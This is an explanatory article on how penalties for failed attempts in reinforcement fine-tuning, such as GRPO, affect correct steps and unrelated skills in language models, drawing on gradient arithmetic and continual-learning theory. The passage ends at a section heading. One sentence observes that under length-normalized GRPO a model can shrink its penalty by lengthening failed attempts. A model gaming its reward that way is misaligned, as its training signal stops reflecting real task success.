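# Does penalizing failed attempts in reinforcement learning erase a language model's other capabilities?

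## How reinforcement fine-tuning punishes a failed attempt

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A failed attempt often contains much correct work, and the penalty applies directly to that work too. The penalty can also affect the many skills that the training tasks don't use, because those skills depend on the same weights. Whether this does lasting harm has to be tested, and different kinds of harm need different evidence.

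### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. When given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar.

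Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but applies it to a smaller, carefully chosen set of questions and answers. Each training step raises the probability of the tokens in an example answer, and no step penalizes a failed attempt.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does not use example answers. The model writes its own, and in the version most relevant here, a checking function returns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up the prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts a final number in a box, and the function compares that number with the correct answer, 77. For programming tasks, the function runs the model's code against a set of tests. Everything the model generates in one attempt, including its reasoning, any tool calls and the answer, is called a trajectory, and the whole trajectory receives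 a single reward.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. It sampled 16 attempts per question and rewarded correct final answers in the right format, without scoring the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The size and direction of the push

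The rule behind these methods is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). For a prompt x and a trajectory y, it reads:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the current model writes y in response to x. The gradient, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The advantage A measures how much better or worse the attempt scored than some baseline. If A is positive, the weights move along the gradient and the trajectory becomes more likely. If A is negative, they move the opposite way, which is called a negative update.

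The probability of a trajectory is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the rule splits into one term per token. Text returned by a tool or a website adds no term, because the model's weights do not determine it.

A common way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

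Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, using the version of the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two successes carry a total of +3.46 and the six failures −3.46, so the group sums to zero. Other mixes of success and failure give very different numbers:

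| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

So the penalty for a failure depends on the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It is largest on prompts the model usually gets right and zero when every attempt fails. Groups with no successes are common on hard problems. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of Olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training. Some of the pattern in the table comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. In the example with two successes, the advantages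 would then be +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure.

### Why correct steps share the penalty

When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, GRPO gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. All the tokens in one of the six failures above get −0.58, from the restatement of the problem to the arithmetic error that made the answer wrong. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), provides a separate signal for each token, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. PPO does this by training a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from each point onward. GRPO drops that network, which saves a lot of memory but loses the per-token signal.

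A failed attempt can contain a lot of correct work. Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed mathematical attempts, and more than 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step. The share of correct work can be even larger for agents, meaning models that act over many turns with tools. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering setup with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. In such a setup, one wrong tool call on the third turn draws the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) makes the same observation about useful and redundant actions by agents that operate graphical interfaces. Researchers call this general problem credit assignment.

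However, attempts at the same prompt often begin alike. If all eight attempts open with the same sentence, that sentence receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, and these cancel out. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves more generally that any passage opening several attempts in effect receives their average advantage. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. The paper also reports that such overlaps are frequent in actual training on mathematics.

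This cancellation protects many sound openings, but the net push can also make them less likely. Suppose five of the eight attempts share a sound opening and only one of the five succeeds. Their average reward is 0.2, which is below the group's 0.25, so the opening gets a net push of about −0.12 per attempt and becomes less likely, even though it led to one of the two correct answers. The cancellation also requires identical tokens, so it doesn't apply when two attempts make the same valid step in different words.

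Averaged over many attempts, training makes a step more likely if it leads to success more often than the alternatives at the same point. A correct step that the model usually builds on successfully will therefore tend to become more likely, and the penalties from occasional failures are noise. But training runs use only a few attempts per prompt (16 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and Yang and colleagues argue that with hundreds of steps per attempt the noise can overwhelm the signal. Averaging also does not protect a correct step that the model cannot yet follow up. If the model nearly always slips when it uses a valid method, and a cruder method sometimes works, the valid method will steadily become less likely.

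### What can suffer without being at fault

A penalty might make the model less likely to produce the sound steps in a failed attempt or correct answers to the same prompt, and it might also weaken unrelated capabilities. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others.

To find out whether training suppresses the correct steps in failed attempts, a researcher has to label each step as right or wrong, then compare the probability of each right step, given the same preceding text, before and after the update. Even a clear drop might not mean harm, because a correct step is not always useful. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that a small model had failed in 128 attempts each. With 32 fresh attempts per problem, the model solved 40 of them at least once. When it continued from the steps before its first mistake, it solved only 31. When it continued from those steps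 plus a proposed correction to the mistake, it solved 80. The correct steps were of little use without the correction, so making such steps less likely might do the model little harm.

A correct answer to the same prompt is a separate trajectory, though it may share much of its wording with the failed one. Researchers can measure the effect on a known correct answer directly by comparing its probability before and after a single negative update for a wrong answer. Over a longer run, a more practical measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in four has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. Across a set of problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@8 falls if the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve but loses the rare methods that sometimes solved the others.

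An unrelated capability is a skill the model had before fine-tuning that the training task neither uses nor tests, such as translation in a model that is learning algebra. Forgetting is a measured drop in something the model could do earlier, found by comparing benchmark scores from before and after training. The choice of benchmark matters because a benchmark can detect forgetting only in the skills it tests. Reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems improved *DeepSeekMath* on every benchmark its developers reported, in Chinese as well as English, but all of these benchmarks tested mathematics. The gains are good evidence of transfer to related problems, but the benchmarks did not test translation or factual recall.

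### Why forgetting does not convict the penalty

Models forget even when training contains no penalties. *DeepSeekMath* describes a pretraining experiment in which a small model was trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The second stage cut its scores on two programming benchmarks, from 25.0% to 12.2% on HumanEval and from 40.0% to 17.0% on MBPP. Every training step raised the probability of some text, without marking any attempt as a failure. When the code and mathematics were instead mixed in a single stage, the model scored 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP.

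Supervised fine-tuning can do the same. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a street-navigation task, in which models were trained with directions such as "north" and tested with directions such as "left". Supervised fine-tuning reduced per-step test accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning, which does penalize failures, raised it to 91.8%.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in the source of their training text as well as in their use of penalties, so comparing them doesn't show that penalties are harmless. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the model trains on attempts sampled from its own current version. Eight fresh attempts at a problem are on-policy data, but a worked solution from a textbook or an attempt the model made a thousand updates ago is not. (In practice, some of the data can be slightly out of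 date. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the later batches came from a slightly older version of the model.) On-policy training requires smaller changes because the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own text.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the penalties by repeating the training without them. They would keep the same starting model, prompts and on-policy sampling, but set the advantage of every failed attempt to zero. In the eight-attempt example, the two successes would keep their +1.73 and the six failures would contribute nothing. If the model forgets just as much, the penalties were not needed to produce the loss. If the loss disappears, they were probably involved.

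Even this comparison needs care, because without the failures the pushes in a group no longer sum to zero. An opening shared by all eight attempts goes from no net push to a total of +3.46. The two runs may also learn at different speeds, and a run that has barely changed the model is unlikely to have damaged it much. A fair test compares the runs at equal success on the training task, or at least includes a measure of how much each model has changed.

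Researchers usually measure that movement with KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and after training gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Swapping the two models gives about 0.22, so the order matters. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Many training recipes subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the objective to keep the model near its starting point, so researchers also have to hold that term fixed when they remove the penalties for failed attempts.

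Lambert reports one experiment, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, that independently varied the source of the training text and the presence of negative updates. The source of the text accounted for the whole difference between the methods, and the negative updates had no discernible effect. They measured harm by performance on earlier tasks, so the result is evidence about forgetting but doesn't show what happens to sound steps inside a failed attempt.

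## The arithmetic of a negative update

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when a negative update makes one token less likely, the others together must gain what it loses. Which ones gain depends on how likely the penalized token was to begin with, and sensible alternatives sometimes lose probability too.

### Penalizing a single token

Before writing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

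p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The policy gradient uses the slope of log p_s, where s is the token that the model actually wrote. Raising that token's own logit raises log p_s at a rate of 1 − p_s. Raising the logit of any other token k lowers log p_s at a rate of p_k. An update with an advantage of −1 and a step size of η goes the opposite way:

- the logit of the penalized token falls by η(1 − p_s)
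- the logit of every other token k rises by ηp_k

The rises add up to exactly the size of the fall, but each token's share is proportional to its current probability, so the model's favourite gets the most. Suppose there are four possible tokens and the step size is 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After penalizing D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
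| After penalizing A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Penalizing D changes the four logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. Exponentiating multiplies the probabilities by 1.82, 1.28, 1.11 and 0.39, which brings their total to 1.54, and the softmax then divides each by 1.54. B and C lose probability even though their logits rose, because their multipliers are smaller than 1.54. D loses only about 0.04 of probability while A gains 0.11, and the rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not penalize. Penalizing A instead changes the logits by −0.40, +0.25, +0.10 and +0.05, and B, C and D all gain probability.

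A step size of 1 is large, but the same pattern holds for small steps. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derived a rule for the change in the probability of any token i that the model did not write:

Δp_i ≈ ηA × p_i × (C − p_s − p_i)

Here A is the advantage and C is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.435 in this example. When the advantage is negative, an alternative token gains probability only if its probability plus the penalized token's exceeds 0.435. If token D is penalized, the sums are 0.65 for token A, 0.30 for token B and 0.15 for token C, so only token A gains. If token A is penalized, every sum is above 0.60, so all three alternatives gain.

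### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect because it squeezes probability into the most likely output. For a simple softmax classifier, they proved that the penalized output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains. The effect tends to be stronger when the model is already confident and when the penalized output was already unlikely, though they describe these as trends.

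They illustrated this with a simulated classifier with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, a penalty on one of them spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a less even distribution, a penalty on the most likely class helped the other likely classes and left the remainder almost unchanged. But when they penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the favourite rose sharply and every other class fell, including some that had been fairly likely. A penalty on such an unlikely output can have a large effect because the push on its logit, η(1 − p_s), is close to its maximum. (An unlikelihood loss, by contrast, pushes less as the probability approaches zero.)

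In on-policy training, a model learns from its own attempts, so a rare token is penalized only when the model writes it, which for D is one time in twenty. Ren and Sutherland were mainly explaining direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, often written in advance by people or other models. These rejected answers can be very unlikely under the model being trained, and Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured falls in the likelihood of the preferred answers as well in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. On-policy training should cause less squeezing, although an attempt of several thousand tokens will usually include some unlikely ones.

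Researchers disagree about whether penalties in reinforcement learning concentrate a model's probability distribution or spread it out. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing concentrates probability on a few dominant solutions and holds back pass@k. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, its pass@128 on the 2025 AIME did not rise steadily. But rewarding common solutions also concentrates probability, so that result does not show that penalties were the cause. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that when failures dominate a group, the probability taken from them scatters across the vocabulary.

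The four-token example allows for both outcomes, and YSS and colleagues tested them separately. They trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on mathematics, updating it on one class of token at a time. Penalties on likely tokens (probability of at least C) raised the entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, and the model drifted into random text. Penalties on less likely tokens lowered the entropy, and the model improved at first, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text. Rewards for less likely tokens also raised the entropy and ended in collapse, so rewards can destabilize training too.

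The same arithmetic limits the direct damage to sound steps. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, a penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01η. If the probability is 0.5, as it might be for the first word of one of two competing methods, the logit falls by 0.5η, which is 50 times as much. Routine algebra in a failed attempt is therefore fairly safe from the penalty on its own tokens, but the penalty can change the choice of method much more.

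### Why rewards and penalties have the same expected effect

Penalties on different tokens partly cancel. In the four-token example, the model writes A 60% of the time, and a penalty then lowers A's logit by 0.40. The other 40% of the time, a penalty on another token raises A's logit by 0.60. The average change is 0.6 × (−0.40) + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. If every attempt received the same penalty, the expected update would be zero.

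This holds for whole attempts and for every weight in the model. The gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so averaging it over the model's own attempts gives:

Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a version of this proof and credits the result to Williams (1992).

The sum can be split into successes and failures. If P is the model's chance of solving the prompt, the successes contribute ∇P, the direction that raises P fastest. The total is zero, so the failures contribute −∇P, and penalizing them reverses the sign. Giving successes a reward of 1 and failures 0 therefore produces the same expected update, ∇P, as giving successes 0 and failures −1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) uses both halves of this identity to derive what its variant of GRPO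 optimizes.

Suppose a model chooses between a sound method and a crude one with equal probability. The sound method succeeds 40% of the time and the crude one 10%. Each reward or penalty moves the sound method's logit by 0.5, up or down:

- With rewards only, the sound method gains from its own successes (20% of attempts) and loses from the crude method's successes (5%). The expected change is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = +0.075.
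- With penalties only, it loses from its own failures (30% of attempts) and gains from the crude method's failures (45%). The expected change is 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.30) = +0.075.

So the sound method becomes more likely even when training uses only penalties and most attempts that use the method fail. *TTPO* (2026) describes rewarded attempts as offsetting wrongful penalties on correct tokens, and warns that training on failures alone removes this offset. In expectation, penalties on the alternatives also offset the wrongful penalties, but only if the model samples those alternatives often enough.

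The identity holds for every weight, so it also holds for the first-order effect on unrelated capabilities. If training on a set of algebra problems weakens translation, rewards alone and penalties alone should weaken it equally. Penalties can do more harm than rewards only if one of the identity's assumptions fails.

### Where the equality breaks down

Real training departs from those assumptions in several ways, the most basic being that it uses few samples. If each update in the two-method example sums the pushes from a group of eight attempts, rewards alone lower the sound method's logit in about 9% of groups, and penalties alone lower it in about 24%. Penalties are noisier here because failures are three times as common as successes and their pushes mostly cancel. Penalties can be less noisy than rewards when failures are the rarer outcome. GRPO subtracts a baseline from the rewards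 to reduce this noise. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that a baseline can greatly reduce the variance of the update without changing its expected value.

That guarantee holds only when the attempts come from the current model. Suppose an older version gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If training penalizes all of the older version's attempts equally, the expected change is +0.3 for the first logit and −0.3 for the second. The penalties no longer cancel and instead push the model further in the direction it has already moved, whereas equal rewards would pull it back toward the older version. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable shift in the baseline amounts to supervised fine-tuning toward the older version's outputs.

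GRPO corrects for stale data by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling. In the two-token case, ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 restore the balance exactly. But GRPO also clips these ratios to keep updates small, and the clipping treats rewards and penalties differently. With a typical upper limit of 1.2, a rewarded token whose probability has tripled since sampling no longer contributes to the update, while a penalized one gets three times the usual push. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) points out that this push has no upper bound, so a few failures can dominate a group. Together, reusing data and clipping can change the update substantially. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports an angle of about 47 degrees between the clipped update and an on-policy one.

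Some versions of GRPO, including the one that Shi and colleagues describe, also divide each attempt's contribution by its length. Rewards then favour short successes over long ones. Short failures are penalized most, so a model can reduce its penalty by making its failed attempts longer. YSS and colleagues saw the bias toward short successes in a method that trains only on successes and gives each one a similar total weight regardless of length. Late in training, the model's answers often shrank to terse templates.

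Group normalization changes the balance between rewards and penalties. In a large group, a success has an advantage proportional to 1 − P and a failure has one proportional to −P. Multiplying each by its half of the identity shows that successes contribute a fraction 1 − P of the expected update and failures contribute P. On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, 90% of the expected update therefore comes from penalizing the few failures. Without those penalties, the expected update would have the same direction but a tenth of the size.

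Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies the whole update by 1/√(P(1 − P)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time. When Hernandez and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 36.4% of GRPO's gradient budget went to prompts with a success rate of at least 90%. With their alternative, which limits the weight on easy prompts, the share was 10.0%.

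Most training runs use an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, which Hernandez and colleagues used. It divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, measured as a root mean square. A weight that receives a gradient of 1 at every step has the same average as a weight that receives 20 at every twentieth step and 0 otherwise. Their root mean squares are 1 and about 4.5, so the second weight moves less than a quarter as far. Two training signals with the same expected gradient can therefore move the model by different amounts.

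### How a penalty reaches other text

The logits for every piece of text depend on the same weights, so an update for one attempt also changes the probability of text that the model did not write. Let g_j be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt j, and A_j its advantage. A basic policy-gradient step changes the weights by η Σ_j A_j g_j. For any other text y′, whose log-probability has the gradient g′, the first-order effect is:

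Δ log p(y′) ≈ η Σ_j A_j ⟨g′, g_j⟩

The inner product ⟨g′, g_j⟩ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if making attempt j more likely also makes y′ more likely. A penalty on attempt j then makes y′ less likely. If the inner product is negative, the penalty makes y′ more likely, and if it is zero, the penalty has no first-order effect on y′.

The squeezing effect is a special case. For two different tokens in the same context, the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the logits is C − p_s − p_i, which is the factor in the rule from YSS and colleagues. For B and D it is +0.135, so a penalty on D also lowers B's probability. For A and D it is −0.215, so the same penalty raises A's probability.

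*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) shows what the inner product depends on when the two texts are attempts at the same prompt. In the model's final layer, each pair of tokens contributes the overlap between their prediction errors multiplied by the overlap between their hidden states (the internal vectors from which the model computes its logits). The earlier layers add another term. Attempts that the model represents in similar ways can therefore interfere strongly, even when one is right and the other is wrong.

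They then proved that penalties can lower the likelihood of every attempt in a group, including the successful ones. The result has four assumptions:

- All the attempts are for the same prompt, and their advantages sum to zero.
- Every correct attempt has a positive advantage and every other attempt has a negative one.
- The cosine similarity between any two attempts' gradients is above some positive number δ. (Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients, and equals 1 when they point the same way.)
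- The shortest gradient among the penalized attempts, multiplied by δ, is longer than the longest gradient among the rewarded ones.

The proof compares the most that the rewards can raise an attempt with the least that the penalties can lower it. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, the positive advantages sum to +3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46. Suppose the gradients have a length of 1 for successes and 1.2 for failures, and every cosine similarity is above 0.9. The rewards can raise any attempt in the group by at most 3.46 × 1 = 3.46 units, while the penalties lower it by at least 3.46 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 3.74 units, so every attempt becomes less likely. The lost probability goes to attempts that the model did not sample, which may be better or worse. If the failures' gradients had a length of 1.1, the penalties could lower an attempt by as little as 3.43 units, and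 the theorem would not apply.

Li and colleagues proposed that this kind of interference causes an instability in tool-using agents, in which entropy repeatedly surges and subsides. They studied agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping. The hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts overlapped heavily, and the average log-probability of correct attempts declined during training. Just before one surge, the penalized attempts had larger average inner products with the rest of their group than the rewarded attempts did. After the surge, that pattern weakened and partly reversed.

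This timing fits their explanation. The decline in log-probability is weaker evidence, because they averaged over the correct attempts the model produced at each step, and the mix of those attempts may have changed. They also added a training loss that makes the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts easier to tell apart. With GRPO, this loss raised one small model's success rate on the shopping task from zero to 79.69%, and it reduced the entropy surges across tasks and models. These results support the explanation, although the loss could have helped in other ways.

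### From the same question to an unrelated task

The softmax results, including the squeezing effect, describe how a model chooses the next token after one particular piece of text. They can explain why a correct continuation loses probability when training penalizes a different one in the same place, but they don't show that the model will get worse at a separate skill such as translation. The theorem from Li and colleagues covers more text, but only attempts at a single prompt. Even the "unrelated responses" that Mouiche and Bahi tracked don't test other skills.

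The inner-product formula extends to unrelated tasks, since y′ can be any text. Ren and Sutherland derived a related formula in which the effect of training on one input on the model's predictions for another depends on how similar the model's gradients are for the two. They illustrated it with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, and hardly changed its answers for dissimilar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to language models that refuse harmless requests, to estimate how training on one prompt changes the first token of the response to another.

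Similarity in this sense depends on the model's weights, and two tasks that look unrelated to a person may still use some of the same weights. Penalties on algebra would cause a lasting loss in translation only if the inner products between the two were large enough to matter and positive more often than negative over many updates. Rewards can cause the same loss when the inner products are negative. The formula doesn't determine the size or sign of the inner products, so researchers have to measure them or measure the change in translation directly.

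## What continual-learning theory predicts

Continual learning is the study of how neural networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Researchers developed most of its theory for supervised training, which has no failed attempts to penalize. In this theory, forgetting depends on how training changes the network's weights, so rewards and penalties matter only through the changes they cause.

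### The addition experiment

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units for two digits and an arithmetic operation, 50 hidden units, and 24 output units for the answer. The network practised sums containing a 1, such as 1 + 7 and 7 + 1, until it made no mistakes. Then it practised only sums containing a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though later authors often call it catastrophic forgetting.

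Forgetting occurred because both sets of sums depended on the same weights. Each digit switched on three input units and shared two of them with the next digit, so 2 + 7 used many of the same connections as 1 + 7. Training on the new sums changed those connections, and no old sums were included to counteract the changes. But shared weights also allow a network to generalize. French explains that early remedies that reduced the overlap between a network's internal representations also reduced forgetting, but often made generalization worse.

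Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the collapse and then tested how much the network had lost. After the second stage, it answered 12.5% of the old sums correctly. They retrained it on a mixture of the old sums and unfamiliar ones containing a 3. Its score on the old sums reached 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five, and it relearned them faster than it learned the unfamiliar ones. The weights had kept some information about the old sums even though most of the network's answers were wrong. French adds that later studies also found deeper losses. A fall in a language model's benchmark score may likewise overstate what training has erased, and a short period of retraining can help check this.

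Broad pretraining also gives a language model an advantage that the addition network lacked. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning. Language is highly structured, and pretraining covers a great deal of it. However, pretraining on a narrow task offers little protection, even when the later training is reinforcement learning. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing, then used GRPO to teach it a task based on odd and even handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the clothing task fell from 88.7% to 16.7%.

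### The first-order account

Let L_old be the loss on an old task (lower is better) and g_old its gradient, which points in the direction that raises this loss fastest. For a small change Δ in the weights:

change in L_old ≈ ⟨g_old, Δ⟩

Supervised training on a new task moves the weights by −η g_new, so the old loss changes by about −η⟨g_old, g_new⟩. This is the previous section's inner-product formula with losses in place of log-probabilities. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls it transfer when the inner product is positive, so that learning one example also improves the other, and interference when it is negative, so that learning one example damages the other. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models and splits the inner product into a contribution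 from each weight.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, turned the formula into a training method. They stored a few examples from each old task and used them to compute the old gradients. Whenever the first-order formula predicted that an update would raise an old task's loss, they replaced it with the nearest update that the formula predicted would not. On 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, ordinary training reduced accuracy on earlier tasks by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas their method raised it by 5. The formula was therefore accurate enough to guide training, at least in a small network.

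In the first-order account, the sign of the advantage matters a great deal for a single attempt in reinforcement learning, because if a reward would raise the old loss, an equal penalty would lower it by the same amount.

### The second-order account

If the model has learned the old task as well as it can, its weights are at a minimum of the old loss. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order term vanishes. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, therefore use the next term of the Taylor expansion:

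change in L_old ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the old task's loss in each direction, and Δ is now the total change in the weights since the model learned that task. Replacing Δ with −Δ leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss on the old task is 5a² + 0.05b². The loss is lowest at a = b = 0. Its curvature is 10 for a and 0.1 for b, so moving a away from zero raises the loss 100 times as much as moving b the same distance.

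| Change from the minimum | Rise in the old loss |
|---|---|
| a moves by +0.1 | 0.05 |
| a moves by −0.1 | 0.05 |
| b moves by +0.1 | 0.0005 |
| a moves by +0.2 | 0.20 |
| a moves by +0.1 ten times | 5 |
| a moves by +0.1 five times and −0.1 five times | 0 |

Equal steps in opposite directions do the same damage. A step in b does a hundredth as much damage as a step of the same size in a. Doubling the step in a quadruples the damage. Ten equal steps in the same direction do 100 times the damage of one, but if the steps cancel, they do none. If each step had a random sign, the average damage would be 0.5, ten times that of one step.

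The damage also accelerates, because each step leaves the model where the old loss is steeper. The first step in *a* raises the old loss by 0.05 and the tenth by 0.95. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes the same progression, in which interference is slight while the accumulated change is small but can eventually outweigh the progress on the new task. In the rotated-digit experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, ordinary training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 8 percentage points with one pass over each task's data, 25 with two passes and 40 with five.

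Several experiments support the idea that curvature affects forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on one image task and then another, using dropout and other settings that tend to find flatter minima. Using these settings only on the first task cut forgetting by about three quarters. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar benefit in language models. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model with a method designed to find flatter minima, then fine-tuned it on computer code. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. Neither of these experiments tested penalties for failed attempts, because the later training was supervised in both. Training for flatness may also change a model in other ways, which could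 explain some of the benefit.

How much a network forgets also depends on the direction in which training moves its weights. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that networks starting from the same minimum forgot very different amounts depending on the second task. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, found something similar in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They taught it mathematics with GRPO, then gave it ten steps of supervised training on one of three kinds of text. It kept about 50% of its mathematical accuracy after training on incorrect mathematical solutions, 84% after faulty code and 95% after news summaries. The summaries came in much larger batches, so the smaller drop in accuracy was not due to less data.

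### Why the sign of the advantage matters less than it seems

A reward and a penalty for the same attempt move the weights in opposite directions. If the loss on an old skill is at a minimum and the two steps are the same size, they damage the skill equally. The damage from an update depends on its size, its direction relative to the curvature of the old task's loss, and whether later updates continue or cancel it. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) compares two ways of computing updates and similarly notes that the old task's loss depends on the resulting change in the weights, regardless of which method produced it.

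Penalties could still do more damage than rewards indirectly, by producing larger or more persistent changes. Updates to a token's logit shrink as repeated rewards make the token more likely, but grow as repeated penalties make it less likely. On-policy training limits this effect because the model rarely writes such an unlikely token, but training on stored failures can keep lowering the token's logit.

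Noise in the updates also causes damage. In the earlier example of a sound method and a crude one, rewards alone and penalties alone gave the same expected update, but the penalties were noisier. If the sound method's logit is treated as a single weight that starts at a minimum of some old loss, its expected squared movement after one group of eight attempts is 0.815 with rewards alone and 1.815 with penalties alone, so the penalties do about 2.2 times the expected damage. The gap narrows with repetition because steady movement accumulates faster than noise. After 100 groups it would be under 3% if the probabilities stayed fixed. In directions with no steady movement, the gap would remain because noise is the only source of damage.

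### When the old skill is not at a minimum

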